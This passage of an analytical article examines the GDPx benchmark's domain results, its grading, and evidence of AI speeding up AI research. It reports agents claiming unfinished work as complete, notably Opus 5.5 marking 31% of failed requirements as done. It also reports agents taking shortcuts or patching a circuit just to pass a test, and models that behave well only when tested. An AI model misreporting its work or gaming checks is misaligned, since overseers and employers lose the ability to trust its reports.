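Kan and colleagues left alignment out of their list of winners, and almost every model scored zero in finance and law. The website's charts also include seven models that aren't in this table, so a model's rank here may differ from its rank in the full list. One of the seven, GPT-6.1 Terra, must have scored higher than DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, because it is in the middle of the cost-performance frontier (the set of models that no other model beats on both price and score) and DeepSeek is at the cheap end.

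### Chips and devices

Chip designers write a circuit as code, usually at the register-transfer level (RTL), which describes how data moves between storage elements at each tick of the clock. They simulate the code to check that it behaves correctly. Other programs then turn the code into a layout of transistors and wires, which must meet targets for speed, area and power.

SemiAnalysis's *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) explains that companies would pay for help with chip design because their design teams are under immense pressure to cut validation from years to months. *Introducing the LBC-bench Leaderboard* (Berke, 2026), which announced an industry group's public chip-design benchmark, says that language models could help at many stages, from drafting RTL to explaining why a verification run failed, but that their abilities vary widely.

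A typical verification problem might be a circuit that gives a wrong result once in several million clock cycles. The agent gets the code, the specification and a log of the failed simulation, and has to find the cause. The first visibly wrong signal can be far from the fault. The agent could take a shortcut and patch the circuit just to make this simulation pass, but a second, hidden simulation would expose that.

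Opus 5.5 came first in this domain at launch. On 18 November, OpenAI announced that its models had optimised circuits used in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models, and that GPT-6 Astra had made progress on the design of processor cores. GPT-6 Astra could be very useful to a chip team without being the best model in the GDPx domain, because a company working on its own chip can pick problems that suit the model, run it many times and keep the best circuit, whereas GDPx fixes the tasks and averages three attempts.

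According to OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, hardware engineers have to combine mechanical parts, electronics, software and manufacturing requirements. They use specialised tools to draw parts, lay out circuit boards and run simulations. Much of the difficulty comes from how these elements of a device interact. In a small wireless sensor, for example, a metal screw too close to the antenna weakens the signal, and a thicker plastic wall strengthens the case but traps heat. An agent can therefore meet every requirement for the circuit board and still design a device that can't be assembled.

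Opus 5.5 also won here. Chip and hardware design both involve long cycles of running a tool, reading the errors and correcting the design, so one general skill may explain both wins, but that is a guess.

### Quantitative trading

Quantitative traders look for patterns in market data that predict prices, turn them into trading rules and test the rules on past data. This last step, called backtesting, is full of traps:

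- A rule that earns 0.05% per trade before costs loses money if fees and other costs come to 0.06%.
- A rule that uses the day's closing price to choose a trade for that morning will look brilliant in a backtest, but nobody can follow it.
- An agent that tries 200 worthless rules will find about ten that pass a statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate.

A task could ask an agent to build a trading rule and then grade the rule on data from a period the agent never saw. That would catch all three mistakes, but luck would affect the grade, because a good rule can lose money for months. Tasks with a calculable answer, such as pricing a complicated financial contract, avoid this problem but cover less of the job.

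Kan and colleagues named Opus 5.5 as the winner at launch, on tasks from a single data partner, Third Moment.

### Materials science

An agent with only a computer can simulate how atoms behave, analyse measurements, or recommend which candidate materials a laboratory should try first, but it can't make a new alloy or battery material.

A simulation nearly always returns a number, but if its settings are too coarse, the number is wrong and may still look plausible. A specialist repeats the calculation with finer settings until the answer stops changing, and tests the method on a material whose properties are already known. An agent that skips these checks may confidently recommend the wrong candidate.

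GPT-6 Astra was the best model in materials science at launch. Kan and colleagues wrote that it won "convincingly" in RSI but didn't use that word here, so its lead in materials science may have been smaller.

By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 had probably overtaken Opus 5.5 in some or all of the three domains it won at launch. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3% overall, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4%, while Opus 5.5 scored 12.0%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 7.3-point lead over Opus 5.5 adds up to about 80 points across the eleven domains, and since it was weak in software engineering, it must have been far ahead in others.

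### Software engineering

A software engineering task often starts with an existing program and a request to add a feature or fix a bug. The agent has to find the relevant files, work out why earlier programmers wrote them as they did, make the change, and check that everything else still works.

In the launch post, Gemini 4 Carbon "edges out the win" in software. By late November, Kan and colleagues judged that Google's models were decisively behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's in virtually all domains. That wording allows for an exception in software, but Carbon's lead there was small, and Fable 5.2 may well have overtaken it.

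It apparently didn't go to GPT-6.2 Astra, which the November post's headline describes as "bad at SWE" (software engineering). A model can be very weak in one domain and still lead GDPx comfortably. If GPT-6.2 Astra scored zero in software engineering, it would need to average only 21.2% in the other ten domains to reach 19.3% overall. "Bad" could mean worse than its predecessor, or poor for a model that leads overall.

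Kan and colleagues also find OpenAI's newest models extremely unpleasant to work with. They blame very heavy reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success, combined with poor example answers in another part of training. If they're right, the same training might also hurt the models' software work, where an engineer often has to infer what other people want. But they don't use it to explain the models' software scores.

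### Passing tests and finishing the job

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) examines more closely how some of these models fail at software work. The benchmark is set in a simulated software company and has 101 assignments built from 101 real code repositories in 11 programming languages.

In *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that each assignment starts with a handoff note of about 200 words. On average, the important requirements are spread among six of the 26 simulated colleagues. The agent has eight hours to collect the requirements, resolve contradictions, write and test the code, and leave its own handoff note. The reference solutions add an average of almost 3,000 lines of code in 60 files. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass.

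| Model | New tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 (7.9%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 (6.9%) |
| Seed Evolving, the best of the other nine | 39.1% | 1 of 101 (1.0%) |

To test whether the agents fell short because they didn't find out what their colleagues wanted, Lei and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests GPT-6 Astra passed rose from 63% to almost 79%, but it still completed exactly eight assignments. If each assignment had six independent requirements, that rise would have increased the completion rate from about 6% to 24%. The extra information evidently fixed parts of many assignments but rarely the last remaining fault.

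The detailed records of Opus 5.5 suggest poor follow-through. It sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Colleagues asked it to wait in 450 cases, and in 153 of them it never followed up. In 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, the agent knew the requirement but implemented it incorrectly. Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as finished, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. This may be the worst failure for an employer, because somebody has to check all the work reported as finished to find the errors.

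A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, simulates the agent's colleagues in this company. Real colleagues might remind the agent about an unanswered question or take days to reply, so the failure rates could be quite different in a real company.

Other software tests show similar gaps. Faisal reported that coding agents averaged 78.1% on Stripe Evals, a test of integrating online payments, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents. None came close to meeting the requirements, and recurring failures included unsupported claims that the work was complete.

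Some models do score well under strict grading with simulated colleagues. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested agents on 56 simulated nine-hour workdays, each with 15 colleagues and nine business systems. A day counts as solved only if the agent fulfils every required responsibility and takes no prohibited action. Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, although 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. Fable 5.2 is newer than the two leaders on SWE-CoWork, which explains some of the difference in scores. The amount of code in a SWE-CoWork assignment probably explains more of it, because each additional file gives the agent another chance to make a mistake.

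Carbon's narrow win in GDPx's software domain is hard to interpret. The domain probably gives partial credit, so Carbon may have completed slightly more of each task without finishing more tasks. On SWE-CoWork, changing the measure reversed the order of the top two models.

### Why are the profiles so uneven?

At launch, a model that led in one domain could trail in another. Kan and colleagues observed "meaningful spikiness" in all the leading models, and sometimes very similar peaks in models from the same family.

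Because of these peaks, counting domain wins can be misleading. Opus 5.5 won three of the five domains in this section and GPT-6 Astra won only one, but GPT-6 Astra moves into first place in the alternative ranking, which leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Finance and law add almost nothing to that ranking, so GPT-6 Astra must have a higher total than Opus 5.5 across the five domains in this section plus RSI. Its leads in RSI and materials science, perhaps helped by software engineering, outweighed its three losses.

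Some of the unevenness between domains is surely luck. If a model had a true success rate of 15% in every domain and was graded pass or fail on 19 tasks in each, its measured score in a domain would typically be off by about 5 to 8 points, depending on how similar its three attempts at the same task are. It could easily get 8% in one domain and 22% in another with no difference in ability. Partial credit would usually make these swings smaller.

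Luck in individual attempts can't explain why related models peak in the same domains, because each model's luck would be independent. But shared peaks don't necessarily reflect a family's special strengths. If the materials tasks are easier than the trading tasks, nearly every model will peak in materials science, whoever made it. Comparing each model with the average of all models in the same domain would check for this. A family has its own profile only if its members tend to be above or below that average in the same domains.

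Related models may instead share a few specific pieces of knowledge. If four of the 19 chip-design tasks depend on the same technique, and every Claude model happens to know it, chip design will be the strongest field for all of them. That result would be real for these 19 tasks but might disappear with 19 different ones.

If model families do have their own profiles, shared training is the most likely cause, though this is conjecture. A company may train several models on much of the same text and in the same practice environments, or train a small model on a larger one's answers. Buying many practice environments for chip design would then improve the company's whole family in that domain. Expertise in a field doesn't seem to be enough, since OpenAI designs its own chips but Anthropic's model won chip design at launch. A company's models may also have similar safety classifiers, which would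 lower all their scores in cybersecurity and biology.

The rollouts could help show whether related models score alike because of shared training or by coincidence. Shared training becomes more plausible if the models solve the same tasks and make the same mistakes at the same step. If they reach similar domain scores by solving different tasks, the resemblance is probably a coincidence. A chip designer who likes Opus 5.5 but finds it too expensive might try Sonnet 5.5 first, but the resemblance is a reason to do so only if it extends beyond the benchmark's tasks.

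## Why does nearly every model score zero in finance and law?

At launch, Kan and colleagues reported scores of exactly 0 for nearly every model in finance and law. Both domains use binary grading by default, so a model's answers can be mostly right and still score 0.

An average GDPx domain has about 19 tasks, and each model attempts each task three times, for a total of 57 attempts. A model with a 5% chance of success on every attempt would fail all 57 about 5% of the time, so a single model could score zero even if it can occasionally finish these tasks. But bad luck can't explain why nearly all of the 20 models scored zero.

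### What the work looks like

Living Context wrote the finance tasks and Chakra wrote the legal ones. Chakra also builds its own finance tasks, and Chakra Labs' *Task factories for useful intelligence* explains how. Professionals from private equity, hedge funds and investment banks write these tasks, and Chakra grades them with a combination of code checks and rubrics, which are lists of requirements that a grader checks one by one. Chakra may well grade its legal tasks similarly, though a legal memo leaves less for code to check.

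Other benchmarks have published examples of similar work. *DeepFinance* (Hahn, Shibata and colleagues, 2026) has 21 tasks from private equity and investment banking that take a professional 27 hours on average. In one, a manager writes that the investment committee will meet that afternoon about buying a company called Corliss. The seller wants $50.5 million at completion and another $3 million later if two parts go into production. The manager asks what the buyer would have to pay, what price to recommend and how the shareholders would split it. The agent gets 18 files, including ledgers, contracts, emails and a chat export, and the rubric has 136 requirements.

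The reference solution multiplies sustainable yearly earnings of $7.52 million by 8.735, the median ratio of value to earnings among comparable companies. After debt and a small adjustment, the shares are worth $53.9 million, and the recommended offer is $50.8 million in cash. An agent that used the 2025 earnings of $7.18 million without adjusting them would undervalue the company by about $3 million, and would probably get the recommended price and the shareholders' payouts wrong too.

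In a legal task published by the AI company Harvey, the agent reads the contracts of a company that a client may buy. It has to find every clause that limits a change of owner or a transfer of the contract, and write a report for the deal team. If it misses a clause, an important customer might be free to leave after the purchase.

### How small errors add up to zero

Suppose a task has $n$ requirements and an agent meets each one with probability $p$, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all of them is $p^n$. With 20 requirements and a 90% chance for each, that chance is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. With 50 requirements, it is about 0.5%. The last column of the table uses 84 requirements, the average in DeepFinance.

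| Chance of meeting each requirement | All of 20 | All of 50 | All of 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12.2% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 95% | 35.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% |
| 98% | 66.8% | 36.4% | 18.3% |
| 99% | 81.8% | 60.5% | 43.0% |

A model whose answers are 90% right, but which has only a 0.5% chance of full credit on each attempt, would score zero over 57 attempts about 74% of the time.

Binary scores can also hide progress and later exaggerate it. On tasks with 50 independent requirements, raising a model's chance of meeting each one from 90% to 95% adds about 7 points to its score, but raising it from 95% to 99% adds more than 50. GDPx's finance and law scores could therefore stay near zero for several generations of models and then climb quickly.

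One early mistake often causes many others, so errors aren't independent. Hahn and colleagues found that a wrong earnings figure or completion date can make the debt calculation, the fees, the valuation and the investors' returns wrong too. For a given average score, this clustering makes perfect answers more common. Suppose 100 attempts at a task with 50 requirements miss 500 requirements in total, for an average of 90%. No attempt is perfect if each one misses five, but 80 are perfect if the other 20 start from a wrong figure and miss 25 each.

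Uneven difficulty has the opposite effect. An agent that always meets 49 of 50 requirements but never meets the last one averages 98% and scores zero. Something like this happened in one of the DeepFinance acquisition tasks, where a different closing date would have lowered the required offer by $1.25 million. Frontier models missed the saving in every attempt, although in several they noticed that the buyer could choose the date. Under binary grading, that one requirement would have given every attempt a zero. Test-makers who look for tasks that the best models rarely solve will probably keep many with a requirement like this.

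The grader's mistakes also compound. If a grader marks 2% of met requirements as unmet, a perfect answer to a task with 50 requirements gets full credit only about 36% of the time.

### What partial credit reveals

In late November, Kan and colleagues switched finance and law to partial grading for their alternative leaderboard. They still called both domains extremely difficult, even though GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 had come out by then. The switch adds information only if models earn different amounts of credit in these domains. If GPT-6.2 Astra still scored zero in both under binary grading, it averaged 23.6% in the other nine domains.

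DeepFinance shows more clearly how much partial credit a model can earn without finishing a task. GPT-6 Astra met the most requirements, 57.6%, but its lead over the next three models was not statistically significant. The weakest of the 22 setups met 10.9%. With 84 requirements per task, binary grading would probably have given every setup a score at or near zero, hiding the large difference between the best and worst. The rubric also covers sources and judgement, so an agent loses credit for a correct number if its source can't be traced.

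In law, models can be much closer to a complete answer and still fail. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) introduced a test with 120 private tasks from Harvey. Fable 5 led in July, meeting 93.6% of the requirements but completing 14.2% of the tasks, and 13 of the 28 models completed none. Vals AI, another testing company, also found on Harvey's benchmark that the five models that met the most requirements each met at least 95.55% of them but got few tasks fully right.

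The current version, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, also gives zero for any material hallucination, a false statement that would mislead the reader on a substantive point. These are some of the results at the highest reasoning setting:

| Model | Requirements met | Material hallucinations per task | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
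| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.6% | 0.03 | 8.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

GPT-6.2 Astra met only 3.2 percentage points more of the requirements than GPT-6 Astra but scored almost twice as high. Muse Spark 1.3 met the most requirements of the six models but came fourth because it made so many false statements.

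These results also suggest that binary grading only partly explains GDPx's zeros in law. With an 8.6% chance of full credit on each of 19 GDPx tasks, GPT-6 Astra would have about a 0.6% chance of scoring zero if its three attempts at each task were independent, and an 18% chance if they always had the same outcome. Several other models from the GDPx launch also score well above zero on Harvey's tasks, so it's very unlikely that nearly all of them were unlucky on GDPx. GDPx's legal tasks are probably harder than Harvey's, or its grading is stricter.

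### Why do other tests give such different scores?

Models score high on some tests of finance work. On Vals AI's *Finance Agent*, which covers core tasks of a financial analyst, Fable 5.2 led in November with 69.47%, and Opus 5.5 scored 67.85%.

The contrast with APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of investment banking, corporate law and consulting, is more surprising because that test also demands complete answers. An agent succeeds only if it meets 100% of the rubric on a single attempt, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*. When *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test in January, the best model scored 24.0%. By late September, Sonnet 5.5 led Mercor's results with 75.5%, and Gemini 4 Argon has since overtaken it with 82.4%, according to Mercor's *APEX newsletter*. Artificial Analysis runs the test with its own harness and a larger set of tasks,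 and Qwen4 Max leads its *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark* with 59.1%.

The number of requirements per task probably explains much of the gap. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of its grader on 1,407 hand-labelled requirements from 337 attempts, which suggests about four per task. If the requirements were independent, a model would need to meet only about 93% of them to complete 75.5% of such tasks. Astra for Law meets a slightly larger share on Harvey's test but scores only 20.8%. So the models may be about equally accurate on both tests but score lower on Harvey's because each task has many more requirements.

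Clearer tasks also raise scores. For version 1.1, experts audited the tasks three times to make sure that each had a single correct answer the agent could find in the files. Scores rose overall after this revision, so it explains part of the increase since January. Before the revision, some models listed several possible answers, and the old grader gave them credit if one was right. The new grader gives zero for this. If a GDPx task doesn't specify whether to use a mean or a median, an agent can only guess, and under binary grading a wrong guess scores zero for the whole task. With two such choices at even odds, an otherwise perfect analyst would have a 25% chance of passing.

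Even on the revised test, models are inconsistent. GPT-6 Astra, the most reliable, solved only 56.3% of the tasks on all four of its runs. Bennett and colleagues saw models find the necessary information in the messages in one run but not look for it in another.

Scores on longer projects are much closer to GDPx's. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced 91 tasks from four simulated projects that run for several weeks, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy industry. A task can involve hundreds of files, some of which contradict each other. Fable 5 met more requirements than any other model at the June launch, but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met more than half of the requirements.

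Stronger models passed about 55% of the checks that required only the instructions, but about 40% of those that required five or more files. Weaker models often overlooked files or submitted something unusable, whereas stronger ones more often did most of the job but missed some requirements, which binary grading also counts as a failure.

The 3% is probably out of date. Sonnet 5.5 now leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with an Elo rating of 1,811, followed by Opus 5.5 at 1,796 and Fable 5.2 at 1,781. The scale is set so that GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning scores 1,000, which means models have improved a lot. But the rating also reflects analysis and presentation, so it can't be used to update the 3%.

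Finally, SemiAnalysis aimed for success rates below 20%, while Mercor's audits checked that tasks were complex and realistic but solvable. SemiAnalysis made the finance and law tasks too hard. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would have got full credit about six times in 57 attempts, and the two domains would then have helped to tell the models apart.

### Is a draft that is 90% right worth anything?

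Binary grading suits work that a single serious error makes useless, such as a contract. But in a rubric with 50 or 100 requirements, many are less serious, and it's sometimes hard to know in advance which ones matter.

In an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. The agent correctly tells her that either date meets the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but doesn't mention that she will stop meeting it around the end of August 2027. The omission costs her nothing if the sale goes to plan, but it could be expensive if the buyer pulls out and she needs another year. If the rubric includes the deadline, this answer gets zero under binary grading, which seems too low, and perhaps 90% under partial grading,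 which seems too high.

A draft with mistakes can still save a professional many hours. If a deal analysis takes 27 hours from scratch, and checking and correcting the AI's version takes 10, the firm saves 17. How long checking takes depends on how easy the errors are to spot. Hahn and colleagues found that models often calculate correctly from the wrong inputs. In a lending task, for example, agents worked out how much a company could borrow from the wrong earnings subtotal. A reviewer who only checked the formulas would miss this error, and tracing every figure to its source is a large part of the original job. A draft that is 90% right might therefore save very little time in finance.

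There are also compromises between the two methods. Artificial Analysis ignores minor hallucinations in its main legal score, and it separately reports how often a model misses no more than one or two requirements. A GDPx grader could likewise give zero only when an agent fails a requirement that an expert has marked as critical, and partial credit otherwise. For now, partial grading looks like the better default for these two domains, because GDPx is meant to tell models apart and can't do that when nearly all of them score zero.

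### The effect on the overall score

The two zeros lower every model's overall score. If the top models scored zero in both finance and law, Opus 5.5 averaged about 14.7% in the other nine domains (its overall score of 12.0% × 11/9), Gemini 4 Carbon 13.3% and GPT-6 Astra 11.7%. The order stays the same because removing two zeros multiplies every score by the same factor.

This would change once one model started scoring above zero in finance and law. Scoring 20% in both would add 3.6 points to its overall score, which would have lifted GPT-6 Astra from third place to first at launch. If each task had 50 independent requirements, a model would need to meet just under 97% of them on average to score 20%.

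## What do the self-improvement and alignment tasks measure?

Two GDPx domains, recursive self-improvement (RSI) and alignment, cover work on AI itself. Alignment is the work of making models act as people intend. Extrapolate wrote the RSI tasks, and Fleet wrote the alignment tasks.

People use RSI in a weak and a strong sense. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, defines it as AI systems helping to train their successors. That is already happening, since researchers at AI companies use coding agents every day. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, mean a feedback loop in which each generation of AI makes the next one better, which could accelerate progress. They conclude that this hasn't happened yet.

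GDPx's self-improvement and alignment tasks measure how well a model does separate pieces of work that a researcher might otherwise do. The model stays the same throughout the test, so the tasks don't directly test the self-improvement loop.

### What a research task looks like

RSI Bench, which the data company Scale AI released on 2 December, is a good example of how to test this kind of work. About 60 researchers contributed its 45 tasks, which range from choosing training data to making a finished model cheaper to run. In each task, the agent starts with a working baseline, such as a training program, and has to improve on it. The agent can edit, train and measure any number of times within a fixed budget of at most 12 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The grader then runs the submission on a hidden test.

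The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and the best possible result that the agent closes:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{agent's result} - \text{baseline}}{\text{best possible result} - \text{baseline}}$$

If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has closed 63 of 89 points, or 71% of the gap. An agent that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score. A submission that changes nothing is invalid, so an agent can't earn partial credit by leaving the starting material alone.

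Of the 13 models Yi and Gosai tested, GPT-6.2 Astra came first, closing an average of 29.7% of the gap, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Yi and Gosai also attribute the low scores to the agents stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and taking shortcuts.

The pre-training result may look worse than it is. Some tasks are scored against a loss of zero, where loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Zero is impossible on ordinary text, because nobody can predict every next word. Lowering the loss from a baseline of 3.3 to 3.1 closes only 6% of the gap to zero, but could be a large improvement in practice. A score of 29.7% therefore doesn't show how far GPT-6.2 Astra is from a good human researcher, who couldn't reach 100% either.

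GDPx's RSI domain probably gives partial credit, which would raise the same question. The meaning of a 0.3 score would then depend on whether Extrapolate defines a full solution as, for example, a known answer, an expert's best attempt or a theoretical limit.

### Who leads in self-improvement?

GPT-6 Astra won the RSI domain "convincingly" at launch, according to Kan and colleagues. On RSI Bench, however, it scored 24.9%, roughly level with Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

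Its large lead on GDPx may therefore depend on Extrapolate's particular tasks, several of which may require the same skill, such as making code run faster on a given chip. The harness could also affect the lead.

By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 led GDPx overall, and Kan and colleagues judged both "decisively above all other models in terms of raw intelligence". One of them probably leads the RSI domain now. GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely, because its predecessor won the domain and Astra itself came first on RSI Bench, though only by 2.3 points.

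### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

The most direct evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do. In September 2026, it tested Opus 5.5 before release to assess whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model (METR, 2026). METR had access for ten business days and used five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

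Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concluded that the model was far from being able to replace the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures didn't show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development, and the company said the external testing was consistent with this.

From August to October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people also examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

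Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main findings:

- Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.
- On Anthropic's own index, which combines many benchmarks, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).
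- METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.
- AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw "signs of life".

Anthropic's and METR's seemingly conflicting conclusions could both be right. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, just below the doubling that Anthropic hadn't seen. The same calculation with METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives roughly 1.2 to 2.6, so AI could also have more than doubled the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models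 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning because of the redactions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. That claim is too broad, since METR's figure covers only well-specified tasks. Still, nearly all of METR's estimates suggest some acceleration.

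A small experiment is consistent with this. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This pilot compared two models on one task, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

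OpenAI's research team also uses coding agents, as the company's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes. Willison cites it and writes that such work took off there in 2026. But wider use alone doesn't show how much faster the research goes.

### How can agents fail most tasks and still speed up research?

The best model scored 12.0% on GDPx at launch, while METR found that AI was probably making research at Anthropic much faster. Both can be true because researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, whereas GDPx mostly keeps tasks that the best models usually fail.

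Even an agent that often fails can save time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the whole task by hand.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.20 hours | −7% |
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 8% |
| 50% | 2.00 hours | 33% |
| 80% | 1.10 hours | 63% |

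In this example, delegation is worthwhile if the agent succeeds more than one time in six. A researcher who notices that agents nearly always fail at a certain kind of task will stop delegating it, so those failures soon do very little harm. On GDPx, the agent has to attempt such tasks anyway, and they count as much as any others.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. Agents can take over 24 of those hours, but the researcher spends 2.4 hours instructing and checking them. Agents can't do the other 16 hours of work, so the researcher finishes the week's work in 18.4 hours, about 2.2 times as fast as before. If a test-maker chose tasks that agents usually fail, those tasks would come from the 16 hours, and the same agents would score close to zero.

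Research as a whole would speed up less than this, because experiments also need time on scarce chips. Even if agents did their 24 hours of work perfectly and nobody had to check it, the researcher would be at most 2.5 times as fast, because the other 16 hours of work would remain. To speed the researcher up further, agents would have to take over some of those 16 hours. An RSI score can still be useful because a test made of hard tasks can detect when they start to do so.

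*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI) less than a year away, with no clear bottlenecks. The extrapolation assumes that agents will keep taking on work that people still have to do. If they do, scores on hard research tasks should rise quickly. If research speed doubled while those scores stayed flat, that would suggest agents are mostly getting faster at work they could already do.

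So far, scores are rising. On RSI Bench, GPT-6.2 Astra closed almost a fifth more of the gap than GPT-6 Astra, released about a month earlier. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found rapid improvement in METR's own tests, and reported that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Hard tasks will probably become more valuable as easier tests saturate.

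The GDPx score is a poor guide to which company's research is accelerating most, though. METR assessed only Anthropic, while an OpenAI model won the RSI domain at launch. A company's researchers may also use internal models that GDPx doesn't rank.

### Skill at alignment and being aligned

Alignment researchers look for ways a model behaves badly, work out why, and try to fix it. For example, an agent might get a small language model that flatters its users and have to produce a version that doesn't. The agent could train the model to disagree with everyone, which would remove the flattery but ruin the model, so the grader would have to check that the new version still agrees with users who are right.

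Kan and colleagues want the tasks to be representative of their domains, and they treat alignment as another field in which models can be capable. So the alignment score should measure skill at alignment work, but it doesn't show whether the model is itself aligned. A model could be very good at finding deception in other models and still lie about its own work, and an honest model that knows little about training would score close to zero.

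A more cautious model can score lower. Safety classifiers block some of the alignment tasks, perhaps because parts of the job look dangerous out of context. For instance, testing whether a model resists manipulation requires writing manipulative prompts, and a model that refuses to write them loses credit.

Testers must put a model in situations where it could misbehave to find out how the model itself behaves. Anthropic did this with Opus 5.5, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. The model helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Its score in an alignment domain would not show this. METR also treated research ability and alignment separately. Its September evaluation examined whether Opus 5.5 could speed up research and did not assess the model's alignment.

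Kan and colleagues named no winner in alignment at launch, but the overall scores hint at how two of the models compare. Opus 5.5 scored 2.4 points more than GPT-6 Astra overall, or about 26 points summed across the eleven domains. GPT-6 Astra overtakes it when SemiAnalysis leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, so Opus 5.5 must have been more than 25 points ahead in those three domains combined. If that lead was spread evenly, Opus 5.5 was more than 8 points ahead in alignment, but the whole lead could also come from the other two domains. GPT-6 Astra's classifiers may have caused much of the lead.

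The order could easily have changed by late November. GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker classifiers than GPT-6 Astra, but Kan and colleagues found that the newer model itself refuses tasks that the old classifiers blocked. GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment score may therefore have risen less than its ability.

It would be useful to know whether agents are improving as quickly at alignment as at making models more powerful. GDPx has a domain for each, but the two scores aren't directly comparable, because Fleet's tasks may be harder than Extrapolate's. Changes over time are a little more informative. If RSI scores tripled over several generations of models while alignment scores barely moved, that would be a reason to worry, unless refusals were the cause.

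### Could agents do alignment research?

Agents could be useful to alignment researchers even if they score low on GDPx's alignment tasks, because a researcher can have an agent try 30 ways of making a model flatter users less and use only the one that works best.

If each method independently has a 10% chance of working very well, the agent has a 96% chance of finding at least one that does. It would still average only about 10% on GDPx, because GDPx counts every attempt.

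Keeping only the best method requires a reliable way to recognise it. If a failure can be measured, an agent can change the model, run the test and see whether the score improves. The agent can't do this for a failure that nobody knows how to measure, such as a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. Agents could therefore become excellent at fixing known problems and still contribute little to finding unknown ones. To show the difference, an alignment benchmark would have to include both kinds of task and report them separately.

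## How do safety classifiers change the cybersecurity and biology results?

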